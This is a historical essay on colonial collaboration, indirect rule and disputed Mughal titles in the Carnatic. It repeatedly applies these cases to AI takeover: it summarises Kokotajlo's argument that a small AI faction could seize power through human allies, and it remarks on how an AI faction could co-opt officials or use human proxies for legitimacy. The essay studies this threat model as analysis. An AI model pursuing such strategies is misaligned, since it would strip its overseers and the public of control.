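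Bührer and colleagues reserve the term "collaboration" for people who knew they were helping an invader make life worse for their own society. Their example is Ghulam Husain Khan, an Indian official who offered his services to the British in the 1770s while describing how the East India Company was draining Bengal of its wealth. This distinction is useful for assigning blame, but a ruler can use an experienced revenue official whether or not the official feels guilty.

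A more serious objection is that Robinson concentrated on elites. Bührer and colleagues want to include interpreters, clerks, guards and people with little access to power, and they doubt that everyone can be sorted into colonisers and colonised. Reinhard describes colonialism as a system of alliances between European and local elites at the expense of everyone else. The peasants who bore the burden of an alliance usually had no say in it, and their own rulers helped impose that burden.

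It is also hard to predict who will collaborate. Robinson and his colleague John Gallagher suggested in 1962 that aristocracies living by plunder and slave-raiding would fight the Europeans, while commercial and bureaucratic states would come to terms. Robert Ross, in *African Resistance to the Imposition of Colonialism* (1979), calls this hypothesis attractive but untrue. Many states changed sides, and the historian Terence Ranger, whom Ross cites, found that virtually every African state tried to find some basis for working with the Europeans and also had something it would fight for.

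Ross also describes John Lonsdale's study of western Kenya between 1894 and 1908, which shows how the terms of alliance changed. At first the British worked in close partnership with African allies. They then gained enough influence over relations between communities to choose which local leaders to support, but still asked for little in return. Later they demanded labour, many old allies turned against them, and fighting became more common. By the end, leaders who had once joined the British in raids on their neighbours were coercing their own people under British orders, which the early terms of the alliance had given them little reason to expect.

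### Indirect rule in Nigeria and India

Indirect rule means governing a population through its own rulers and notables. In northern Nigeria, which Britain had largely conquered by 1903, Frederick Lugard kept the Muslim emirs who submitted and replaced those who resisted. An emir went on judging cases and collecting taxes through his own officials. He gave part of the revenue to the colonial government and could not safely ignore the advice of a British resident.

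Reinhard reports that 386 white officials governed about 20 million Nigerians around 1940, or one for every 52,000 people. In 1909 the Indian Civil Service, the senior administration of British India, had 1,142 members, 95 per cent of them British. The provinces under direct British rule had about 240 million people, or about 210,000 for each member. A much larger Indian staff worked below them, including 21,466 lower administrators in 1887.

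These ratios understate the force behind the system. Britain also had about 75,000 British soldiers in India, and everyone knew that the government could call on them. Reinhard adds that steamships and the telegraph let a small staff get help within days or weeks. He attributes indirect rule to thrift, since most colonies lost money and the home governments wanted to spend as little as possible.

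The system worked less well where the British had to create the chiefs. Many Igbo villages in south-eastern Nigeria had no single ruler, so officials chose men and gave them certificates of office called warrants. In 1929, thousands of women who feared a new tax attacked the local courts and demanded the removal of the "warrant chiefs". Soldiers and police killed about fifty of the women, and the government then reformed the system. The warrant chiefs got most of their authority from the British, unlike the emirs, whose authority many of their subjects already recognised. An AI faction would likewise gain more authority by winning over a serving mayor than by appointing a new one.

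### The conquest of Mexico

Alliances mattered even more during a conquest, when the invaders had no administration. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) takes figures for Mexico from Wikipedia. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. These estimates are rough, but even the lowest means eighty allies for every Spaniard. Reinhard thinks that without these allies Cortés might have taken a city or two, but no more.

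Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought him when he arrived, then decided to use him against their enemy. In the summer of 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed them. Some of its leaders wanted to, but the others chose to renew the alliance. Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighbouring towns.

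Spain's Indigenous allies in Mexico wanted to defeat a rival and did not expect to become Spanish subjects. Spain could not have ruled Mexico without their cooperation, although they had never consented to its rule.

Reinhard reports that Tlaxcala did not pay the general tribute and stayed out of the *encomienda*, a system that gave Spanish settlers the labour or tribute of particular communities. It kept its own council and social order, and sent embassies to Spain to complain about encroachments. But the Spanish kept expanding, and epidemics destroyed much of the population. Kokotajlo writes, in a shorter account, that the Spaniards broke their treaties and betrayed their allies. This fairly describes the final balance of power, but it leaves out decades in which the Tlaxcalans defended their privileges with some success.

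Some defeated nobles did well too. Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, died during the war, but his daughter Isabel received a hereditary *encomienda* that became the largest in Mexico.

### The conquest of Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years earlier, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar had fought a war over the succession, which Atahualpa had just won. Pizarro asked Atahualpa for a meeting, seized him and used him to give orders to the Incas, then had him killed.

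This made Pizarro welcome among Huáscar's supporters in Cuzco, the capital, who had suffered badly under Atahualpa's generals. He installed one of Huáscar's half-brothers, Manco Inca, as emperor. Manco soon discovered how little power he had and rebelled in 1536. His army wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, partly because other Andean peoples fought for the Spaniards. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

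One of these peoples, the Huancas, wanted to be free of the Incas. They gave the Spaniards soldiers, porters and food, and recorded these contributions on knotted cords. About 25 years later, they presented the records to a Spanish court and asked for compensation. One of their lords went to Spain and came back with a coat of arms, but the Huancas went on paying tribute.

The *curacas*, or local lords, kept their positions throughout Peru and became responsible for delivering tribute and labour. They were rich enough to bargain with the crown. Reinhard recounts that in 1555 Spanish settlers offered the crown 7.6 million pesos to make their *encomiendas* hereditary, and an assembly of *curacas* offered 7.7 million. The crown put off the decision. The *curacas*' subjects fared worse, as the government forced about 1.5 million people from scattered settlements into 614 villages.

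### Kokotajlo's argument about AI

Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo argues that three such successes within a few decades, all from the same small part of Europe, are unlikely to be luck. Better weapons and ships helped, but some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico.

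Kokotajlo guesses that the conquistadors also owed their success to skill in strategy and diplomacy, much of it learned from earlier conquests, as when Pizarro followed a plan similar to Cortés's. An AI system might therefore take over with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, even if it knew little about the world at first. It might succeed even while fighting other AI systems, since the conquistadors also fought one another. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers become the real rulers. The advisers would then use the people who obeyed them to put down those who rebelled.

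Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, objected that disease was the main reason the Spaniards won. Smallpox and other European diseases killed a large part of the population and wrecked the chain of command, so the Spaniards were attacking societies that had already begun to collapse. If so, these cases are weak evidence about whether a small group can conquer a healthy society. Barnett also thought Albuquerque was a poor third example, because he took trading ports and never tried to conquer the large states around them.

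Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque had won without the help of an epidemic, and that Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied with the Tlaxcalans before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He added that even if disease had made the American empires 90 per cent weaker, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett thought this last argument missed the point, because a state that loses most of its people may also lose its ability to act together. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that his conclusion held in times of "chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

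Kokotajlo should probably have kept the caveat. The Inca succession war gave Pizarro his opening, whatever part disease had played in causing it, and the Tlaxcalans' quarrel with the Aztecs gave Cortés his. Kokotajlo makes a good point in reply, that such conflicts are common, but an attacker may still have to wait for one or start one. Conquest took much longer where there was no central ruler to capture, as among the Maya, whose last independent kingdom fell only in 1697. Kokotajlo also overstates Albuquerque's success in saying that the Portuguese plan was complete by 1513. That year, Albuquerque attacked Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it.

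The role of cunning is harder to judge. Kokotajlo infers that cunning mattered mainly because he thinks technology alone cannot explain the results, and some historians would give horses, steel and disciplined formations much more credit. The Tlaxcalans were also pursuing their own plan when they chose to fight beside Cortés. Kokotajlo says his cases prove nothing about AI, but they make it plausible that a small AI faction could gain power with the help of many people who never agreed to be ruled by it. Its human allies might believe, as the Tlaxcalans did, that they were using it against another group of people.

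### The Qing conquest of China

The Manchus tried much harder to be accepted as rightful rulers. They came from the north-east of what is now China and numbered perhaps a few hundred thousand, while the Ming dynasty ruled well over a hundred million people. In 1644 a Chinese rebel army took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. Wu Sangui, a Ming general guarding the frontier, allied with the Manchus, and together they drove the rebels out.

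The Manchu regent, Dorgon, announced that he had come to avenge the Ming emperor and had him buried with honours. He kept Ming officials in their posts and abolished unpopular tax surcharges. His Qing government soon resumed the civil service examinations, so educated Chinese families could hope to gain office and status under the new dynasty as they long had before. Chinese troops and commanders who had changed sides did much of the fighting in the south.

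The Chinese doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven made it easier for the Manchus to rule through local elites. Under this doctrine, a failed dynasty loses its right to rule and a worthier one can receive it. In Beetham's terms, the Manchus could appeal to beliefs that their subjects already shared. No modern constitution offers an AI system a comparable role, so an AI faction that wanted such a role might need a human to hold it on the faction's behalf.

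The Qing also ruled by terror. In May 1645, their troops stormed Yangzhou, which had refused to surrender, and massacred its people for several days. Nanjing, the southern capital, surrendered without a fight a few weeks later. Dorgon then ordered Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear the rest of their hair in a Manchu braid, on pain of death. Frederick Wakeman argued in *The Great Enterprise* (1985) that the order gave the Manchus a perfect test of loyalty. It also let any man in the street see how many others had obeyed.

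But the order to wear the braid provoked people who might otherwise have accepted Qing rule. The town of Jiangyin had already accepted a Qing magistrate when it rebelled over the braid. It held out for about eighty days, and the troops who took it killed most of the inhabitants. Wu Sangui rebelled in 1673, when the government moved to take away his private domain in the south-west, and the war lasted eight years. The dynasty survived until 1912, but no one can say how much of that was due to the examinations and how much to the memory of massacres like the one at Yangzhou.

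### Resistance on either side of the Vichy line

The political scientists Jeremy Ferwerda and Nicholas Miller tried to isolate the effect of local government in a 2014 study of wartime France. After France's defeat in 1940, the German army occupied the north and the Atlantic coast, and a French government based at Vichy ran most of the south. German troops also entered the south in November 1942, but Ferwerda and Miller argued that French authorities there kept more power than those in the north. They compared municipalities just on either side of the old demarcation line. If the Germans had drawn the line more or less arbitrarily at the local level, these places should have differed mainly in who governed them.

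Ferwerda and Miller found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side, which they attributed to co-optation. Political groups given a share in government were less likely to resist, and violence was greater where the excluded groups were strong. This is close to what Robinson would have predicted.

Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro challenged the study in 2016. They argued that the Germans had placed the line to keep important railways on their own side. Railways were a common target for sabotage, so that side would have seen more attacks whoever governed it. Kocher and Monteiro found that the apparent effect of local government vanished once they took the railways into account. Ferwerda and Miller defended their result in a reply.

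Kocher and Monteiro also questioned whether the two zones were governed differently enough for the comparison to be valid, since French officials and police worked for Vichy in both. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews for deportation in and around Paris, deep inside the German zone. Because the Germans relied on French collaboration in both zones, comparing the zones could not show how the Germans would have fared without it.

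## French and British claimants in the Carnatic, 1749–1801

Robinson wrote about foreigners who bargained with local rulers, but sometimes it is unclear who the ruler is. After 1749, two men claimed to rule the Carnatic, the coastal region of south-eastern India around Madras and Pondicherry. Each was a *claimant*, a person with a disputed title to rule whom an outside power may back. The French trading company supported one, and the British East India Company came to support the other. The claimants needed the companies' soldiers, and the companies wanted trade, tax revenue and a lawful-looking reason to be fighting in India. Both sides kept much of their correspondence, so historians can see fairly well what a title was worth to them.

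### The Mughal hierarchy

On paper, the government of the Carnatic had three levels. The Mughal emperor in Delhi was sovereign. Below him, the Nizam of Hyderabad governed the Deccan, a huge southern province that included the Carnatic. Below the Nizam, the Nawab of Arcot governed the Carnatic itself.

In practice, the emperor had little control over the south by the 1740s. Nizam al-Mulk, one of the highest nobles of the Mughal court, had become viceroy of the Deccan in 1713, and from the 1720s he ran it largely as his own state. He formally appointed the Nawab, who already held power in Arcot, to show that Arcot was subordinate to Hyderabad. Later Nawabs kept trying to escape this subordination. *The Power of Parwanas* (Hodges and Chatterjee, 2022) repeats another historian's description of them as rebel dependants of overlords who were rebels themselves.

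Both rulers still showed the emperor great respect. The Nizam received a *farman*, an order from the emperor, in a tent put up for the purpose, and held the document above his head in submission. Nizams, Nawabs and other great nobles issued lesser orders called *parwanas*. A parwana might instruct an official or grant someone a right, such as the right to a village's taxes. Its value depended on the issuer's authority, which came, at least formally, from Delhi.

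### Two disputed successions

Nizam al-Mulk died in 1748. His second son, Nasir Jang, succeeded him, but a grandson, Muzaffar Jang, claimed the position too.

The Carnatic had its own dispute. Anwaruddin Khan had been Nawab only since 1744. Before that he had been regent for a boy from the previous dynasty, the Nawayats, until an Afghan soldier murdered the boy. Some people suspected Anwaruddin of arranging the murder. Chanda Sahib, a Nawayat general, had spent years as a prisoner of the Marathas, a powerful confederacy based in western India. In 1749 he came back to recover the Carnatic for his family.

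The challengers joined forces, and so did the men they were challenging. Over the next few years, death changed the names on both sides:

| Office | Claimants with French support | Their rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nizam of Hyderabad | Muzaffar Jang (killed 1751), then Salabat Jang | Nasir Jang (killed 1750), then Ghazi-ud-Din Khan (died 1752) |
| Nawab of Arcot | Chanda Sahib (killed 1752), then his son Raza Sahib | Anwaruddin Khan (killed 1749), then his son Muhammad Ali, whom the British supported |

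Joseph-François Dupleix, the governor-general of the French company, joined the challengers because the French were losing influence to the British under Anwaruddin's rule. In August 1749 the allies defeated and killed Anwaruddin at Ambur, west of Madras. Wibulsilp (2019), in *Nawabi Karnatak*, concludes that bribery and treachery decided the battle more than fighting did, although tens of thousands of men took part. The main source for the treachery is the official chronicle of Anwaruddin's family, who had an obvious reason to blame traitors.

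Muhammad Ali, Anwaruddin's third son, was holding the southern fortress of Trichinopoly. He asked Nasir Jang and the emperor to recognise him as Nawab, and offered the British a valuable district near Madras in return for troops. In 1750 Nasir Jang marched south with a large army, imprisoned Muzaffar Jang and confirmed Muhammad Ali as Nawab. But in December some of Nasir Jang's Afghan allies conspired with the French and killed him, so Muhammad Ali lost the overlord who had recognised him. Muzaffar Jang was freed and became the new Nizam.

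### Troops in exchange for grants

Muzaffar Jang held his installation as Nizam at Pondicherry, the French headquarters, in January 1751, and gave titles and land revenues to Dupleix and his officers. One surviving parwana, or written order, granted Dupleix the island of Divi, near the port of Masulipatnam. It required local landlords and officials to pay the island's taxes to him, but required nothing of him, not even the customary loyalty to the regime. In return, Dupleix sent the officer Charles de Bussy with French and Indian troops to escort Muzaffar Jang to Hyderabad.

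Within about a month, before the Nizam, Muzaffar Jang, got there, the Afghan nobles who had betrayed his uncle killed him too. The next Nizam might cancel his grants to the French. Muzaffar Jang's minister, Raghunath Das, took a pile of papers from his pocket and showed the French that Salabat Jang, another son of Nizam al-Mulk, would confirm all of the concessions and enlarge some of them. The French helped put Salabat Jang on the throne.

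Hodges and Chatterjee argue that parwanas had become almost literally a political currency. A would-be ruler who was short of cash could use them to pay soldiers with the right to collect future taxes. Those who accepted such a grant had a reason to keep him in office, because they could lose their investment if he fell. They could also lose it if the taxes turned out to be smaller than he had said. Dupleix and his wife received villages from Salabat Jang, and gave them up to the company after finding that the revenues had been greatly overvalued.

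Grants also helped create the authority they were supposed to rest on. In June 1749 Muzaffar Jang let it be known that the emperor had sent him a farman for the Deccan, and he promptly appointed Chanda Sahib to the Carnatic. Chanda Sahib's title was worthless unless people accepted Muzaffar Jang as the Nizam, so Chanda Sahib's son told the French to receive Muzaffar Jang's letters with the pomp they had shown to Nizam al-Mulk. Muzaffar Jang and Chanda Sahib were equally careful with the commanders of local fortresses. Nizam al-Mulk had confirmed these men in office on small sheets of paper without envelopes, but the new parwanas came in grand covers.

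Dupleix had seen that these documents could make a man's career. His predecessor, Pierre Benoît Dumas, had obtained a parwana from the Nawab allowing the French to mint rupees, and the French crown mentioned it when it made him a nobleman. Dumas also received the revenues of several villages for sheltering Arcot's nobles during a Maratha invasion. He went home very rich, and Dupleix took over managing the villages.

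### Muhammad Ali's appeal to Delhi

In early 1751 Muhammad Ali still had parwanas (written orders) from Nasir Jang, but Nasir Jang was dead, and they could not protect him against the current Nizam, who supported Chanda Sahib. Muhammad Ali therefore appealed to a higher authority, the court in Delhi. He gave the British letters for the emperor and for Ghazi-ud-Din Khan, Nizam al-Mulk's eldest son, who was at court, and asked them to send the letters by sea through Bengal.

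After Nasir Jang's death, the emperor named Ghazi-ud-Din Nizam. A farman announcing this reached Trichinopoly in late March, with a letter in which Ghazi-ud-Din told Muhammad Ali to act as military governor of the Carnatic. Muhammad Ali put up a tent to receive the farman, had music played and guns fired, and wrote to tell the British about it.

A few weeks later, Dupleix sent Muhammad Ali Salabat Jang's offer of safe passage if he surrendered Trichinopoly. Muhammad Ali refused and sent back copies of his documents from Delhi to show that Salabat Jang had no right to offer him anything. Dupleix replied that parading a collection of parwanas only proved that Muhammad Ali would never obey his superiors. In private, Dupleix seems to have accepted that the documents were genuine.

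Dupleix now wanted a farman of his own and had to get it through Hyderabad. Raghunath Das kept assuring him it was on its way. Dupleix complained that the minister was "clever as a weasel" and was using the promise to keep French troops around him. Salabat Jang also made sure that French officers were watching when he received letters from the emperor. For a while he had the use of a European-led army in return for little more than the hope of a farman, though historians have often treated him as a French puppet.

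He also had to reassure his own supporters. In 1752, according to a hostile account, he feared they were about to desert him for one of his brothers. When an ordinary letter arrived from a courtier in Delhi, he put up the tent, went inside with the usual ceremony and announced that he had received farmans from the emperor.

### Trichinopoly and Arcot

Meanwhile, Chanda Sahib and the French had marched on Trichinopoly. According to the family chronicle, Chanda Sahib had 60,000 men, including 2,000 Europeans, though Wibulsilp suspects this is an exaggeration. Muhammad Ali became so ill that he nearly died. The neighbouring chiefs changed sides, two-thirds of his army deserted and his companions wanted to sue for peace.

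Muhammad Ali recovered, and in August 1751 the British tried to relieve him by attacking Arcot, the capital, while most of Chanda Sahib's army was away at Trichinopoly. Robert Clive, a company clerk turned soldier, seized the town with one of Muhammad Ali's generals. British tradition credits Clive with the plan, but Wibulsilp attributes it to Muhammad Ali. Chanda Sahib sent his son Raza Sahib to retake Arcot, but Clive held its fort for about fifty days and beat off a final assault in November.

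Sources differ on how many men took part. Wibulsilp writes that Clive defended the place with 200 men against some 15,000. Thomas Macaulay wrote in an 1840 essay that Clive set out with 200 British soldiers and 300 sepoys (Indian soldiers trained in the European manner), had about 320 men left when the siege began, and faced about 10,000. Some of the difference may come from the date at which writers count the garrison and whether they include the sepoys and Muhammad Ali's own men. By either account, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by at least thirty to one.

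The siege mattered mostly for its effect on people who had not yet chosen a side. Until then, the British had looked like much poorer soldiers than the French, but now Indian rulers could see that they might win. Nand Raj, a powerful figure in the neighbouring kingdom of Mysore, lent Muhammad Ali an enormous sum and brought more than 5,000 Maratha horsemen and 10,000 infantry to Trichinopoly. Muhammad Ali had secretly promised him the fortress there. The rajas of Tanjore and Pudukkottai soon sent troops too.

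By the middle of 1752 these allies and the British had broken the siege. Chanda Sahib gave himself up to the commander of the Tanjore troops, who had him beheaded.

Dupleix's farman finally reached Pondicherry shortly afterwards. He added gifts, music and a procession to its entry into the town, and a sympathetic French observer reported that many people thought it was a comedy. Dupleix boasted about the quality of the paper, but the emperor had only approved of French friendship with Salabat Jang in a few vague words and had not mentioned any of the grants.

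The French position at Hyderabad was also getting worse. A parwana appeared in Salabat Jang's name recognising Muhammad Ali as Nawab, and a furious Dupleix wondered whether his enemies at court had forged the seal. The raja of Tanjore wrote to ask which of Salabat Jang's orders he should obey, those from Muhammad Ali or those from the French. Dupleix then tried to make Murtaza Ali Khan, the commander of the fortress of Vellore, the new Nawab. He told Bussy to obtain a parwana stating that Murtaza Ali Khan would govern only as Dupleix's deputy. Murtaza Ali Khan did not want to take part and opened negotiations with the British.

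### The Sadras conference

Neither company could win outright, and the cost of a war between two nations officially at peace was alarming both companies' directors at home. In early 1754 their representatives met at Sadras, a Dutch town between Madras and Pondicherry. Thomas Saunders, the governor of Madras, would discuss nothing until the French recognised Muhammad Ali as Nawab. Dupleix refused, although Chanda Sahib's death had left him with no serious candidate of his own.

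The British company said it was only an ally of the lawful government. The French company claimed a right to take part in governing the Carnatic, because Muzaffar Jang had made Dupleix commander of all the territories from the Krishna river to the sea. As evidence, the head of the French delegation, a Jesuit named Lavaur, brought parwanas from Hyderabad and a copy of the emperor's farman.

Saunders had told his deputies to find out the dates of the French documents, hoping to refute them. The British interpreter, Muttukrishna, noticed that the seal on the copy of the farman bore the Islamic year 1133 (1720–21), some thirty years too early. The French withdrew their papers and refused to show them again until the British produced Muhammad Ali's.

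The French deputies said that clerks in Delhi had used the previous emperor's seal on the copy. This could be true, since 1133 falls in that emperor's reign. Dupleix later insisted that the original in Pondicherry bore the year 1163, which would have been right. In private, the British deputies thought that Dupleix's contact in Delhi had deceived him, but they told the raja of Tanjore simply that the document was a "Cheat".

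The British case was also weak because they had come to the conference without any documents. They explained that, as only the Nawab's allies, it was not their place to hold his papers. Saunders then wrote urgently to Muhammad Ali for copies attested by a *qazi*, an Islamic judge, but they arrived after the conference had ended, and the French doubted them too.

### Two readings of the documents

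Hodges and Chatterjee and Wibulsilp use many of the same events and reach different conclusions about how much Mughal documents mattered.

Hodges and Chatterjee argue that rulers and companies used grants to obtain armies and form coalitions, and that this worked even if nobody was loyal to the emperor. A claimant needed a grant because his rival had one, and each new grant gave the other side a reason to seek a better one or to challenge the man who had issued it. They find hints in the diary of Ananda Ranga Pillai, the French company's Indian agent, that Ghazi-ud-Din's parwana helped to draw Mysore and Tanjore to Muhammad Ali's side, though they add that both states also had their own interests in joining the war.

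Wibulsilp thinks that hardly anyone in the south regarded Mughal approval as decisive during a war. Local men seized power first and asked for recognition afterwards. They often pretended to have received it already, since Delhi was too weak to punish them. In this view, Muhammad Ali worked so hard for a farman chiefly to impress the British. The East India Company was afraid of offending the Mughals and needed a legitimate reason for its actions to give its directors in London. It often pressed Muhammad Ali to obtain the emperor's official approval, and he reminded it in letter after letter that he was the emperor's governor.

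The order of events supports Wibulsilp's account of the war. Muhammad Ali had his farman by the end of March 1751, but his position remained desperate until the British sent reinforcements and Clive took Arcot. Nand Raj joined him only after that, in return for the promise of Trichinopoly. Chanda Sahib was defeated even though the reigning Nizam recognised him throughout.

The documents probably mattered to others besides the British. Salabat Jang apparently thought that a farman would stop his supporters from leaving, and he staged his ceremony for them. As in any struggle for an office, a title helped officials and chiefs guess whom others would obey. When the raja of Tanjore asked whose orders to follow, he may have been sincere, or he may have been politely waiting to see who won, but even then he was using the documents as his excuse. Both sides also forged farmans, and the Company could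 prove that some of the letters sent to it were false. The forgers probably expected somebody to accept these documents.

On both readings, people in Europe were an important audience. A director in London or Paris could not judge whether Muhammad Ali or Chanda Sahib was more likely to win, but he could understand that his employees were helping the lawful governor against a rebel. Dupleix wanted a parchment copy of one of Salabat Jang's farmans, with all the gold lettering, to show in France. Saunders, in arguments clearly meant for readers in Europe, accused Dupleix of breaking the "fundamental laws of the country".

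The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because grants could be in constant use without deciding who won a war. Muzaffar Jang and then Salabat Jang secured Dupleix's help with grants, and Muhammad Ali's papers made it easier for the British to help him, but grants could not keep a chief on the side that looked likely to lose.

### Why the British could not drop the Nawab

Muhammad Ali had more leverage over the Company than his title gave him. When he first asked for military help, he threatened to make an agreement with the French if the British refused. He also agreed to pay for the whole war.

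Muhammad Ali couldn't pay his debt to the Company, and this helped him because the Company would never recover its money if he fell. His fall would also give the French the Carnatic. For these two reasons, the Madras government concluded in September 1753 that it had to support him "to the utmost extremity." According to Wibulsilp, it had already stopped making its support conditional on the emperor's approval. The Company also knew that he had cheated Mysore by refusing to hand over Trichinopoly, but it was prepared to fight Mysore for him anyway.

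Nand Raj was in a similar position for a time. He was furious about Trichinopoly but hesitated to break with Muhammad Ali because he was afraid of never getting his money back. In 1753 he saw a better chance of recovering his losses with the French and joined them, but he went home unpaid in 1755.

The French government had decided to dismiss Dupleix before the Sadras conference even met, because his ventures in Indian politics had become too expensive. His successor made a truce with the British in October 1754 and agreed to stay out of the quarrels of Indian princes. War between the companies resumed in 1756 as part of the Seven Years War, and the British won. Muhammad Ali then collected the recognition he had wanted since 1749:

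- **1763.** In the Treaty of Paris, Britain and France recognised him as the lawful Nawab. He had no part in the negotiations, but Raza Sahib could no longer count on French help.
- **1765.** The emperor, Shah Alam II, sent a farman that made his office hereditary and the Carnatic independent of Hyderabad. British troops had defeated the emperor's army and its allies the year before, and Clive, by then governor of Bengal, negotiated the terms.
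- **1768.** After a brief war, the Nizam of Hyderabad gave up all claims over the Carnatic in a treaty with the Company and the Nawab.

He now had the best title in southern India, and he owed most of it to the Company.

### What the title bought in peacetime

After the war, Mughal connections may have become more useful. Muhammad Ali struck coins in the emperor's name and had mosques mention the emperor in Friday prayers. Nizam al-Mulk's links with the Mughals had made it easier for him to recruit soldiers and administrators from northern India, where many people saw the south as foreign and remote. Wibulsilp suggests that Mughal links also helped recruitment for the Carnatic, which was badly short of soldiers and administrators. This is an inference from the Nizam's case, but a reasonable one.

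The Nawab also used his rank against the Company. In 1770 Sir John Lindsay arrived in Madras as an envoy from the British king and began to call him "Highness", although the Company's people had always written "Excellency". Josias Du Pré, the governor of Madras, objected that the Nawab was only a *faujdar*, a Mughal provincial officer, and had never been a sovereign. The Nawab produced his farmans and letters from other Indian rulers to prove otherwise. He also demanded that the Company's Persian letters to him use a heading that people in India reserved for superiors.

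The Company's officers replied that they were the nawab's equals, because the emperor had made the Company revenue minister of Bengal in 1765. The Company had obtained that Mughal title by defeating the emperor, and was now using it to dispute the rank of a man whose own title it had helped to obtain. By late 1772 Du Pré had changed his mind and the Madras council had agreed to "Highness", though its members were still bitterly divided over the Persian heading.

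The argument over forms of address had practical consequences. The Nawab wanted the king's letters delivered to him in public because accounts of the ceremony "would be written everywhere and talked of all over the country". Wibulsilp stresses that his main audience was local. Public respect from the British king made him look superior to the Company's governor and gave him a second British patron to play off against the Company. When he quarrelled with the Dutch over pearl fishing, he sent an ambassador with instructions to mention the king's protection, and the British fired a thirteen-gun salute as the ambassador left. But the Nawab's rank gave him no command over the Company's army, on which he still relied.

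### The debts

To pay for military help, Muhammad Ali had granted the Company most of the land around Madras in 1749, 1756 and 1763. The Company knew too little about the country to collect the taxes itself, so it auctioned the right to collect them. The winning bidder in 1764–65 was one of the Nawab's men, with the Nawab as guarantor. The Nawab went on renting the lands, through such agents or in his own name, until at least 1780. The Company expected about 368,000 pagodas (the region's gold coin) from him for 1778–79.

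He often outbid everybody else, and Wibulsilp argues that he was paying for political control as well as revenue. As long as his people dealt with the villages, the Company depended on him for its income. He also obstructed its attempts to survey the land, and no proper survey began until 1779. The directors in London complained in 1775 that he could practically shut the Company up inside the walls of Madras and cut off its food.

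His other method, from the late 1750s, was to borrow at high interest from the Company's employees, who lent to him privately. N. S. Ramaswami, a historian of the Carnatic whom Wibulsilp quotes, thought he did so deliberately, because British creditors would not let him be ruined if his ruin would also be theirs. This worked for a long time, and lenders were still willing to advance him money in 1790.

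The growing interest on the nawab's debts came out of the same taxes he needed to govern. *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis* describes how he borrowed from the Company's servants to repay the Company, and gave the lenders the revenues of fertile districts as security. The loans made the lenders extremely rich and put a crushing burden on the peasants. With those revenues pledged, he had less to pay the Company and had to borrow again.

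In *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the Motion Made for Papers* (1785), the politician Edmund Burke attacked one of the Nawab's loans from Europeans. The Nawab had needed £160,000 to pay off some of his cavalry. A group of Europeans promised him the money, and he immediately gave them the revenue of a territory. Their first payment wasn't due for four months, and they took more than two years to pay in full. Burke inferred that they had paid the Nawab with taxes collected from his own land while charging him 12 per cent interest. Burke was making a case against the government, which had ordered the private debts to be charged to the Carnatic's revenues, and he presented the facts as unfavourably as he could. The House of Commons rejected the motion.

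Creditors depend on a debtor's survival only if they have no other way to get at his income. The Company's servants had lent money to Muhammad Ali, who could order taxes to be paid to them. His debts protected him while the British relied on him to get revenue from the villages. But if the Company collected the taxes itself, his creditors could seek repayment from the Company, so the debts later became a reason to remove him from that role.

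### The treaty of 1801

In December 1781, during a war with Mysore, the Company forced Muhammad Ali to hand over the revenues of the whole Carnatic. He complained repeatedly that it was breaking the conditions. In 1784 the Board of Control, a new body through which the British government supervised the Company, acknowledged him as sovereign of the country and ordered the Madras government to restore the revenues. *Representation and petition*, a contemporary complaint about the Company's conduct, emphasizes this acknowledgement and the new treaty that followed in 1787. Recognition from London got him his revenues back for a time, but a treaty in 1792 let the Company take over the administration whenever there was a war.

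Muhammad Ali died in 1795, having outlasted nearly all his rivals, and his son Umdat al-Umara succeeded him. In 1799 British troops captured the capital of Mysore and found letters there. The governor-general, Lord Wellesley, treated them as proof that father and son had conspired with Mysore, though many historians have found this evidence weak. A Nawab could no longer threaten to join the French or Mysore, because France had no army left in India and Mysore was no longer strong.

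When Umdat al-Umara died in July 1801, British troops were guarding the palace. The Company offered to recognise his presumed son as Nawab if he gave up the government of the Carnatic. He refused. The Company then made the same offer to a cousin, Azim al-Daula, who accepted. Under the treaty he signed at the end of July, the Company took over the whole civil and military administration and the collection of taxes. Azim al-Daula kept the title of Nawab, a household and a fifth of the net revenue.

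The Company hardly needed the Nawab's signature to hold the country, since it already had the only serious army there. But a treaty with a recognised Nawab made the takeover easier to defend in London and let local officials keep working under a familiar name. Fifty years of farmans and treaties had brought the Nawab a good income and a place in ceremonies, but not the means to refuse the Company. The farmers who paid for all of it had no part in choosing either the Nawab or the Company, at Sadras or in 1801.

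Muhammad Ali's creditors kept pursuing his family's debts after his state ceased to exist. The National Archives' *Debts of the Nawab of Arcot* lists letters from 1805 agreeing to the appointment of three commissioners to settle the claims, and a petition from Jane Jodrell about a bond for 86,000 pagodas connected with the Nawab's former physician. The commissioners eventually examined claims for about £30 million and rejected roughly nine-tenths of them.

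The title of Nawab lasted until 1855, when Azim al-Daula's grandson died without a son. The grandson's uncle Azim Jah, a son of Azim al-Daula, expected to succeed him. By then the Company had nothing left for a Nawab to sign. According to *Highness Prince Azeem Jah*, an 1859 pamphlet that takes the uncle's side, the Company announced for the first time in half a century that its treaty with Azim al-Daula did not extend to his son.

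## Rule by force without consent

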